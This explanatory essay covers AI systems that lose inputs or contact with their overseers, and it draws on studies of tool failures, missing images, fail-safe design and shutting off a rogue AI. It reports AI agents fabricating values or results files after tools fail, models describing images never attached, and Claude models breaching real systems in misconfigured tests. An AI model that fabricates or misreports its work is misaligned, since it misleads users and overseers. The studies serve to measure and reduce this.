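Parts of the climate system change slowly enough to stay predictable for weeks or months. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists sea surface temperature, soil moisture and snow cover as examples, and says the two-week limit on forecasts applies only to the fast, chaotic part of the atmosphere. Some tropical patterns also change slowly. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that a version of AIFS adapted for longer forecasts gained about eight days of skill in predicting the cloud component of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of rain that travels around the tropics over one or two months.

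Knowledge of geography or law doesn't drift in this way. A fact of this kind stays right until the day it changes, and then it's wrong. If it has a probability *p* of changing in each period, the chance that it still holds after *t* periods is

(1 − *p*)ᵗ

Suppose a rule on storing medicines has a 5% chance of changing each year. After two years, there's about a 10% chance that the agent's version is out of date. If a supplier's price has a 5% chance of changing each week, the chance that the agent's price is out of date reaches about 10% after two weeks, and after a year there's only a 7% chance that the price has never changed. If a country has a 0.1% chance of moving its capital each year, that chance takes about a century to add up to 10%. Information about mountains and coastlines mostly stays accurate even longer.

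For anything the model knows only from its weights, the count starts at the training cutoff, not at the disconnection. A model whose training data ended 18 months before it was disconnected is already 18 months into those two years. If the system has a legal reference on a local disk, the count for the laws it covers starts at the date of that reference. Some changes are also announced in advance. A legislature may pass a law in spring that takes effect in January, and a system that read about it before being disconnected can apply it on the right day if it has a clock.

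### What a better model adds

Greater intelligence does help a disconnected system keep its picture of the world accurate for longer. WeatherNext 3's forecasts of the upper atmosphere were roughly 5% better than its predecessor's, which Rasp and colleagues equate to six more hours at the same level of skill. That improvement came little more than a year after the predecessor, around twice the traditional pace of about a day per decade. A better model can also infer more from its last observations and distinguish slow patterns from fast ones.

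These gains are limited, however, because a system can't work out by reasoning alone what disturbances happen after the cut. A better model of the clinic might halve the daily variation in insulin use from one vial to half a vial, perhaps by learning which patients come on which days. The estimate would then take 16 days instead of four to become equally uncertain, but the system still couldn't foresee a patient who moved to the area after the cut. For the broom, where each error feeds the next, halving the initial error and all the disturbances adds less than four steps before the error reaches the same size.

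A system that can still act can also slow down the part of the world it has to track. A robot that stops moving no longer has to estimate where it is going, and an agent that has signed a one-year fixed-price contract for insulin doesn't need to know this week's price.

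## Does an AI system notice when an input is missing?

A Kalman filter's uncertainty *P* grows whenever a reading is missing. But if a dead sensor's hub keeps repeating the last value, the filter treats each copy as a new reading, so *P* stays small while the estimate goes wrong. Likewise, a language model can allow for a lost input only if something in its context shows the loss, and even then it may not. In 2026 several research groups tested this by breaking inputs on purpose. "Noticing" here means only that the model's output reports the problem or the agent acts differently because of it.

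### One question, eight kinds of failure

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions that a model could answer only by using a tool. The questions cover 16 fictional company systems, such as a bank, a stockroom and a medical laboratory, and each asks for one exact value, such as the balance of a particular account. Because the systems are fictional, the model's weights can't contain the answers. The researchers forced the model to call the tool and sent back something unusable every time, including on retries.

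In two of the eight kinds of failure, the reply had an error status. In the other six, it had the status "ok" but no usable value. A larger model then sorted the answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value the reply didn't support or withheld the value for a made-up reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide.

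| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The average rate of dishonest answers is 14.10% over all eight rows and 18.8% over the six unsignalled failures. Each row covers 86 questions, so the two rows at zero had no dishonest answers in 172 attempts, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

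The 45.3% figure sounds worse than it is, because Sethi and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication even if it only passes on the unusable content as the value. "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as much as an invented balance, though a nurse would spot the first kind immediately. Outdated values led to fewer dishonest answers but are more dangerous, because an old price looks just like a new one. Only one of the 5,111 answers gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

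The model's instructions told it to base its answer on the value from the tool. Without that instruction, the rate was still 10.17%. With the standard instructions from three frameworks for building agents, the rates ranged from 12.06% to 24.67%. None of the nine such frameworks the researchers checked had instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails.

### A line that declares the result

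Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to begin every answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The instruction listed what counts as a failure, such as an error, an empty result or unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of the 688 questions (14.10%) to six (0.87%).

Telling the model to check the reply, without giving it a failure status to declare, left the rate at 6.54%. The researchers conclude that a model instructed to answer needs an explicit alternative to answering. The status line also helped with the frameworks' own instructions, though less. With the smolagents framework, the rate fell from 12.06% to 5.81%.

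The program that runs the clinic's agent could also search each output for FAILED and hold back any order that depends on what failed. When the tested model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. A missing line is also a warning, because nearly half of the model's answers were fabrications when it left the line out.

However, the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction makes an agent reject good data, which a clinic would need to know. Every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always declared FAILED would have got a perfect score. The instruction's list of failures also leaves out outdated values. If the fridge's hub has been repeating 4 °C since midnight, the reading is present, readable and in the right format, so the agent would probably declare it OK.

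### Half of the rows

An agent on a longer job may use a bad reply several steps before it gives an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with real files and databases and a small local web server. They gave four agents 30 tasks and introduced nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 runs in total. They compared each final answer with the correct one.

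| Model behind the agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many tasks right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The kind of fault affected fabrication more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned partial data as if the call had succeeded, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest report of failure. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

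In one run, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the answer was about a third too low. The agent's arithmetic was correct for the rows it had, and no error message showed that there were others. A separate count of the rows could have revealed the gap.

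Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data the first time it arrives and builds an answer on it. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that agents invent answers after repeated failures have used up their steps. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

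Agents tend to retry when the failure is obvious, so these figures don't show that retrying makes them honest. Better evidence comes from a controlled comparison in which the researchers broke the same call in the same tasks and changed only what came back. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8%, and a plain statement that the data was unavailable in 16.0%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs when it got partial data and in none when it was told the data was unavailable. For the smallest Llama model, the rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

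So an error message doesn't guarantee an honest answer, even though Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after one. Each of their questions relied on a single source, and when that source failed, the system could do little except report the failure. The revenue task and similar tasks offered another way to get the answer, so an agent could continue after an error and get the result wrong.

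Instructions to be honest reduced fabrication only when the failure was visible. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after refused access, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data. Such an instruction can't help if the agent hasn't detected that data is missing.

Without written reasoning, fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. The researchers also tried a monitor that combined a stronger model with code that checked the agent's figures against the tools' outputs. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% with partial data. The monitor started working only after an error appeared, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. A figure like $32,000 would also have passed its check, because it matches the rows the agent received.

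### Pictures that nobody attached

An image can go missing when an upload fails or a program doesn't attach it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any pictures. They tested leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time.

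AI models sometimes answer questions about images they were never given. With no image to look at, Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a crowd, gave a Texas number plate, and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan. Asked what tissue was on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

Models did worse when given a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, and most then described missing pictures 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps did better than the interfaces that other programs use, but they lost this advantage when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". A program could easily add a line like that before an upload fails, giving the model false evidence that the picture had arrived.

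In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. For instance, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on the MMMU-Pro test with the images and 47.9% (829 of 1,730 questions) without them, which is 63% of its original score.

This result is better evidence about the tests than about whether a model notices a missing image, because a model could notice and still guess. Some of those guesses will be right by chance. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions. If a model scores 80% on such a test with the images, random guessing would score about 50%, which is 62.5% of the model's original accuracy.

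The questions also contain clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. It then beat every leading model on new questions from the same test and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had never processed an X-ray, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model used the image.

To get fairer tests, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. This eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests. But many of the questions they removed may well have required the image. Two of the tests have five options per question. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on

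1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%

of the questions. On what remained of one of these tests, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is less than the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning had thus removed the models' lucky guesses along with the questions they could answer from the text.

Weak tests also make a lost input harder for people to detect. If a hospital's model still gets most answers right without the scans, staff who monitor only its accuracy may not notice for some time that the scans have stopped arriving. They could find out sooner by removing the scans from some test questions and checking whether the answers change.

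### Why training leaves this gap

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to ordinary training data, in which each question comes with the right picture. A model therefore gets no feedback on what to output when the picture is missing or wrong, and it answers as it would for a typical picture.

Ignoring the picture may also cost the model little in training. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the picture and *A* the answer. On average, the best model that ignores pictures does worse than the best one that uses them by

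*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where *H* is the uncertainty about the answer in bits. Suppose a picture always settles a yes-or-no question. If the answers are evenly split, ignoring it costs 1 bit per question. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, the cost is only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the questions are, the less training rewards looking at the picture.

As a remedy, the researchers trained models to answer each question only when shown its proper picture, and to decline when the picture was blank, wrong but of the same kind, or unrelated. They did this with ten base models, some more than once. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45.0–88.2% of questions with a blank or wrong picture, and afterwards to 2.9–18.1%.

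After the training, the models no longer described any blank pictures. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made models decline some valid pictures, from 3.5% to 25.0% of them across four training runs of one model. A clinic would have to decide how many good scans it will let a model reject to catch a bad one.

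### Larger and newer models

An agent can notice a failure and still not complete its task, and some studies measure only completion. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, ran seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Each tool call had a 60% chance of working normally. In 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, the completion rate was lower than with reliable tools, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception was a small gain on a set of only 50 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

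Six of the nine kinds of failure in this study were signalled by an error, and these did the most damage. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed 6–15% of tasks with signalled failures and 21–34% with silent ones. This is probably because signalled failures stopped the call from running, while silent ones changed only the data it returned. Advice on when to retry, switch tools or stop raised the model's completion rate by 12 to 25 percentage points for signalled failures. It was less useful for silent failures because nothing in the context showed that something had gone wrong. Completion rose by 8.5 points with partial data and 2.7 with stale data, and fell by 4.6 with false data.

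*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger model copes better with faults by comparing the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Faults cut the average task score across both models from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one. However, most of the faults were permanent errors, and no model can get data from a tool that never works. Larger models may still fabricate less often. The two smaller models that Sethi and colleagues tested, including the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, fabricated more often than their main model.

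Most of the models in these studies were small or at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to the best current ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two tests that the company ran, each with 500 prompts. Prompts in the first had a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, and prompts in the second required a tool that the model didn't have. Mythos Preview invented the missing input in 6.2% of the first set. It made up the use of a tool in 15.2% of the second, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out both a fake tool call and its fake result.

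Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos Preview when tools were missing (10.5%) and slightly worse when attachments were missing (8.2%). In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as less likely than its previous models to hallucinate inputs.

But an absent attachment is an easy case, like a blank picture. These prompts don't test whether a model would question a table with half its rows missing, and progress on absent attachments may not carry over to partial data. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in only 5.5% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs overall, but in 27.2% of those with partial data.

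### Where the error message appears

Even when a tool reports an error, the model's next step can depend on where the message appears in its context. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a temporary error, the right response was to repeat the call. When the error appeared only in the tool's reply, where programs normally put it, five of the first six models repeated the call at most 37% of the time. When the researchers moved the same error into a note in the user's message, those five models almost always responded correctly.

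The effect of the note also depended on whether the failed call stayed in the context. After an error that nobody could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling the tool 95% of the time. This fell to 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call and left only the note, and rose to 100% when they kept the call and put the note after it.

They also gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With ordinary error messages and one model, the agent reported the problem in four of six runs and wrote a results file anyway in two. With another model, it reported the problem in three of six runs and wrote a file in three. It must have made up the results in these files. With the added note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Twelve runs per condition are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can invent data after being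 refused access.

The software that adds the note has to recognise an error first, so it can't help when a faulty reply looks normal. It also missed many real errors. In one benchmark, it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors.

### Clean cuts and partial ones

These results suggest that a system will usually notice when an input is completely cut off but will often miss a partial loss. If the clinic's internet line fails while its model runs on site, every search and email returns an error, and the agent will probably report the problem. If a supplier's catalogue arrives with half of its products missing, the agent may well order from the remaining half without reporting that the rest are missing.

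Partial and false replies are common enough to matter. Iannillo and colleagues used a model to classify problems reported in 1,774 public projects that connect tools to AI systems. Of the failures they used for their tests, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong content without an error, and 9.7% were replies that came late or never. The true share of wrong content is probably higher, because people can report only the failures they notice.

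A program can sometimes detect a silent loss by comparing many readings. Suppose the clinic's fridge sensor reports every five minutes, to a tenth of a degree, and that a working sensor repeats its last reading 30% of the time. A dead one, whose hub keeps sending the old value, repeats it every time. If the odds that the battery has died start at 1 to 10,000, then after an hour of identical readings they are

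(1/10,000) × (1/0.3)¹² ≈ 190

or 190 to 1 in favour of a dead battery, assuming that repeats are independent of each other.

If the hub rounds to whole degrees, a working sensor might repeat its previous reading 95% of the time. An hour of identical readings would then raise the odds only to about 2 to 10,000, and reaching 190 to 1 would take nearly a day. An agent that requests a single reading has nothing to compare it with, however intelligent the model is.

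Sethi and colleagues suggest turning silent failures into signalled ones before the reply reaches the model, though they haven't tested this. The program that runs the tool could count the rows, check that an image is attached, or compare a reading's timestamp with the current time, and return an error if any check fails. For the fridge, the timestamp has to come from the sensor, because if the hub stamps each repeated reading with the current time, the old 4 °C reading will look new every five minutes.

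## Can losing contact make a system more dangerous?

Even when a system detects that an input is missing, it can do damage by responding badly, so someone has to decide beforehand what it should do. Suppose the controller of the clinic's fridge uses a thermometer to decide when to run the compressor, and the thermometer stops reporting. If the controller turns the compressor off, the vaccines get too warm. If it leaves the compressor running, the stock may freeze, which ruins insulin and many vaccines. A better plan is to run the compressor for the share of each hour that it has usually needed, say 30%, and sound an alarm.

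### Stopping or carrying on

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault puts it into a harmless state. On many railways, a weak current runs through each section of track to a relay. If a train on the section or a broken wire stops the current from reaching the relay, the signal turns red. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, usually because it has spare parts. Airliners need this because they can't safely shut down in midair, so they carry several flight computers and can continue to a runway if one fails.

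For many AI systems, neither stopping nor continuing is always right. A stopped car is harmless in a car park, but the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's 2025 blackout blocked an ambulance and a fire crew. The clinic's agent can safely stop ordering for a while if it loses contact with its suppliers. If twelve vials of insulin last six days and a delivery takes two days, the agent has to order more within four days to keep patients from running out.

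### Acting on silence

A stop command can't arrive over a link that has failed. Designers get around this by making the system stop when it loses the signal. Many trains, for example, have a pedal that the driver must keep pressing, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and releases it.

Programmers call the software version a heartbeat. A control centre sends the machine a short message at regular intervals, such as every second, and the machine restarts a countdown each time one arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the machine carries out an action stored on board, such as pulling over. Cutting the link can't prevent the action, because the messages stop and the countdown runs out.

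The countdown has to be long enough that ordinary glitches don't trigger a stop. If 1% of messages are lost at random, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A car receives 86,400 messages a day, so one that stops after three missed messages would stop needlessly about once every 12 days. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have about 260 such stops a day. Waiting for five missed messages would reduce this to about one stop every 39 days for the whole fleet, but each car would then take two seconds longer to react, travelling 30 metres in that time at 54 km/h. Real losses come in bursts, for example in tunnels, so real countdowns need to be longer than the ones in this example.

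A heartbeat shows only that the sender is running, and it continues normally even if a hub keeps repeating an old temperature. Designers therefore also set age limits on data, so the program does not act on a reading whose timestamp is too old.

The right limit depends on how quickly the quantity changes. An agent that can tolerate an error of two vials can use the clinic's stock count for about four days, but it might be able to use a fridge temperature reading for only ten minutes.

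### A drone without its pilot

When a small drone loses its control link, it typically waits a few seconds in case the link returns. It then climbs to a preset height to clear trees and buildings, flies back to where it took off, and lands. This procedure relies on satellite positioning, so if a jammer blocks both the control link and the satellite signal, the drone may have no better option than to land where it is.

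In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). Before a flight, the pilot must check that the control links work and make sure that the drone won't be an undue hazard to people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Part 107 doesn't prescribe a particular lost-link manoeuvre, but it normally requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Larger drones that share the sky with airliners can transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost the link. Controllers who know the drone's planned route can then keep other aircraft away.

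The preset action can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before its operators regained control.

### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't continue a trip, its software tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping in a suitable place. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a late draft of rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The older wording required only a "low-risk operating condition". A car that stops in front of an ambulance could meet the new definition, because it covers crashes but not delays to emergency services.

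Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules the department adopted on 28 April 2026, an operator must monitor each driverless car's link to its remote staff, using a redundant network, and describe what the car does if the link weakens or fails. The operator must also explain how the car will come to a controlled stop if its driving system fails, as far as practicable at a safe distance from moving traffic.

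Since 1 July 2026, operators of driverless cars have also had to

- answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds;
- have remote staff who can immobilise a car or get it moved;
- direct their fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

During the blackout, a San Francisco dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city's first message telling cars to avoid a fire, according to SFMTA. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) traces the new duties to a law from 2024, so they weren't a response to that evening.

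Most of these duties depend on a working network. The two-minute limit applies to the operator's instruction, which a car with no link won't receive. A firefighter can move a car by hand without the network if it has an override system, but the rules don't require every car to have one. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires operators to explain how they decide how many remote assistants to have available, but sets no minimum.

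Operators must now also report immobilisations, but a stop counts as one only if it happens in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive the car. At most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would have counted, because the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them.

Another state law, which takes effect in July 2028, will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The department can also restrict part of an operator's service without suspending its whole permit. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

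### When contact returns

Reconnecting can cause a second failure. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software to hundreds of millions of people, failed around the world for about 24 hours. According to the company's account in Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), the servers that direct incoming traffic had contained an undetected bug since July. Nearly 14% of their capacity was already out of service, and the messaging service Teams had added to their load by switching to them 15 hours earlier.

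When some servers stopped responding, Microsoft's software sent their traffic to the others. This normally keeps a service running, but here it spread the failure by overloading the remaining servers and triggering the same bug. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

As servers came back, the backlog of requests overloaded some of them again. According to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*, mail servers outside Microsoft had also kept retrying undelivered messages, so each restored server immediately had a queue to process. Engineers limited the traffic and restored the servers in groups.

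A simple calculation shows why a backlog takes so long to clear. If a server normally runs at a share *u* of its capacity and every request from an outage of length *T* is still waiting, clearing the queue takes

*T* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

A system that normally runs at 80% of capacity takes four hours to clear the backlog from a one-hour outage, and one that runs at 95% takes 19 hours. To reduce the initial rush of reconnecting clients, programmers make each client wait longer after every failed attempt, for instance one second, then two, then four. They also add a random delay so that clients don't all retry at the same moment.

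Customers also had to be careful during the recovery. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes how the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and applications closed over the weekend while Microsoft's services were recovering. Staff reopened them one by one after checks, and all were working by Monday afternoon. Even if Microsoft reported that its servers were healthy, the council couldn't know from that which of its transactions had gone through.

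### One order or six?

Microsoft said that AI agents hadn't caused the outage. Eurasia Review raises a concern about what an agent with an unfinished task might do in the first minutes after a connection returns.

Suppose the clinic's agent orders 20 vials of insulin through a supplier's website. The supplier's server records the order and sends a confirmation, but the line fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent's context shows a timeout, exactly as it would if the order had never reached the supplier. (The model might also invent a confirmation, as some models did in tests with broken tools.)

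If the program repeats the order five times and only the reply gets lost each time, the supplier receives six orders for a total of 120 vials. If it doesn't repeat the order and the original request was lost, the clinic may run out. Asking for confirmations of confirmations doesn't fully solve this, because the last message can always get lost. But the clinic doesn't need to be certain whether the order arrived if repeating it does no harm.

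Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. A unique order number can make the clinic's order idempotent:

1. Before the first attempt, the program creates an order number and saves it to disk with the details of the order.
2. It sends the number with the order.
3. The supplier's server checks whether it already has that number. If not, it records the number and the order together. If it does, it returns the original confirmation and creates no new order.
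4. If no reply arrives, the program sends the same order again with the same number.

Six requests now produce one order and 20 vials. The program should create the number, not the model, because a model that restarts with an empty context might make up a new number for the same order. The program should also save the number before sending it, in case of a crash in between.

This only works if the supplier supports it, and the supplier may not keep the numbers for long. The payment company Stripe, for example, may delete them after 24 hours, about as long as the Microsoft outage lasted. If the clinic's agent retries after the supplier has deleted the number, the supplier will treat the old order as new. After a long outage, it's safer to check the supplier's list of orders before retrying.

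A duplicate can occur even if the agent never retries. Suppose the agent emails its order on 12 November and the email gets stuck in a queue. The nurse, seeing no confirmation, phones the supplier and orders 20 vials. The next day, the mail server delivers the email and the supplier ships another 20. If the nurse gives the agent's order number on the phone, the supplier can match the two orders.

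The order may also no longer be needed or approved. During the outage, the nurse might have borrowed insulin from another clinic, or the manager might have withdrawn her approval. An order number prevents duplicates, but it doesn't show whether anyone still wants the original, so an approval, like a temperature reading, needs an age limit.

### Who can still call it off?

Losing contact also stops the people in charge from monitoring or recalling the system. If the clinic's agent runs in a data centre and the clinic's line fails, the manager can't see what the agent is ordering or open the web page with the stop button. She could use her phone's mobile connection, unless the login service has failed. According to Eurasia Review, the agent, the override and the backup application may all depend on the same login service, in which case one failure disables all three.

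The EU AI Act has rules about this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. Article 15 requires resilience against errors and faults, and the measures for this can include backup and fail-safe plans. Neither article specifies what a safe state is. Switching off a vaccine fridge, for example, wouldn't be safe because the vaccines would get too warm.

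Under the original Act, the rules for uses such as hiring would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent that only buys supplies is probably not high-risk, and cars and aircraft mostly come under separate EU laws.

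A permission that expires doesn't need a working link to take effect, unlike a stop button. The manager could authorise the agent to spend money for one hour at a time, and a program at the clinic could renew the permission while the line is working. If the line fails, the renewals stop. With a limit of €500 an hour, the agent can then spend at most €500 more, though orders it has already sent still stand. The bank or the supplier has to enforce the limit, because a check on the clinic's own computer would be cut off along with the manager.

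An expired permission could also leave the clinic without insulin, so the manager might keep a small standing permission in place, such as one for ten vials a week from the usual supplier.

### Weapons that continue alone

If a weapon loses contact with its operators, nobody may be able to call off an attack. A Hague convention dealt with this problem before there were computers. In 1907, it banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target. In 2012, a US Defense Department directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves when they lost communications.

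The main argument for letting a weapon continue its attack after losing contact is that the enemy may have cut the link on purpose. If every drone stopped its attack when it lost contact, jamming would stop them all, so some Ukrainian drones keep flying towards a target the pilot has already picked. Other arguments are that an artillery shell can't be recalled either, and that a drone that falls out of the sky may hit somebody else.

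The main argument against letting a weapon continue an attack after it loses contact is that the situation can change. Soldiers may surrender, a ceasefire may begin, or civilians may enter the area. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Without a link, the operator can't cancel it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for limits on how long and over how large an area autonomous weapons may operate, and for human supervisors who can intervene.

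How long the weapon operates alone makes a great difference. Suppose there's a 1% chance each minute that civilians enter the target area. Over the last ten seconds of a flight, the chance is about 0.2%. Over two hours of searching, it is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

The comparison with a shell is therefore reasonable for a drone in its final seconds of flight toward a target that a person chose, but it's a poor defence of a weapon that circles for hours and picks its own target.

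The Soviet Union made lost contact one of the conditions for a nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. Once the leaders had activated it in a crisis, it checked for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, officers in a deep bunker could order a launch. A broken communication line could also have cut contact, so the launch depended on the explosion sensors and the officers' judgement as well.

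## How completely can a networked AI system be cut off?

Someone who wants to disconnect the clinic's agent can start by cancelling its logins, then disconnect the machine it runs on, then the building, then the networks beyond it. Each step closes some routes that the previous one left open, but also disconnects more people who have nothing to do with the agent.

| What to cut | Who can do it | How fast | What stays open | What else breaks |
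| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One account or key | The clinic, or the company that issued the key | Seconds to hours | Every other account | Other software that uses the same key |
| One machine | Anyone who can get to it | Seconds | Sensors wired to it, and copies of the system elsewhere | Other programs on the machine |
| One data centre | Its operator | Minutes | Other data centres | Every other customer in the building |
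| One internet provider | The provider, or a government that can give it orders | Minutes | Other providers, satellite links | The provider's other customers |
| A country | Its government, through the providers | Hours or less | Often a domestic network, approved users, satellite links | Banking, flights, emergency calls |
| The whole internet | Nobody alone | A day or more, and never completely | Private cables, satellites, local networks | Most of what people do over a network |

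### From a key to a building

Cancelling a key is the most precise way to cut off an agent. The agent usually loses access at its next request, although some temporary tokens work until they expire, which may be an hour later. The clinic also has to know which keys the agent has. If the agent has logins for the stock database, an email account and three suppliers, and the clinic cancels one, the agent can still use the other four.

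Unplugging a machine takes seconds, but it stops the agent only if the agent's program or model runs on that machine. A system that is meant to be isolated may also be connected by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected the supposed simulations to the internet.

A data centre's operator can disconnect the whole building, but large services don't depend on one building. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) says that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two of Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon urged customers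 there to back up their data or move to its other regions. Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) reports that the Emirates region still couldn't reliably run customers' applications at the end of April. Only customers with a copy elsewhere could have kept their systems running during those two months.

An internet provider can disconnect a customer or its whole network. On 21 June 2026, a cable cut near the Caribbean island of Saint Lucia took the provider Karib Cable offline for about 20 hours. The country's total traffic fell by about 60%, Ohlsen writes, and the rest continued over other networks.

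### Routes between networks

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, asked whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice without waiting for other countries to agree. This was one of three emergency measures he examined. He considered three targets for a shutdown: the routes between networks, the domain name system, and the physical connections.

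The internet consists of many separately run networks, which belong to organisations such as phone companies, universities and cloud firms. There is no central map of them. Instead, each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. When the clinic's agent contacts a supplier, each network along the way uses these announcements to choose the next one.

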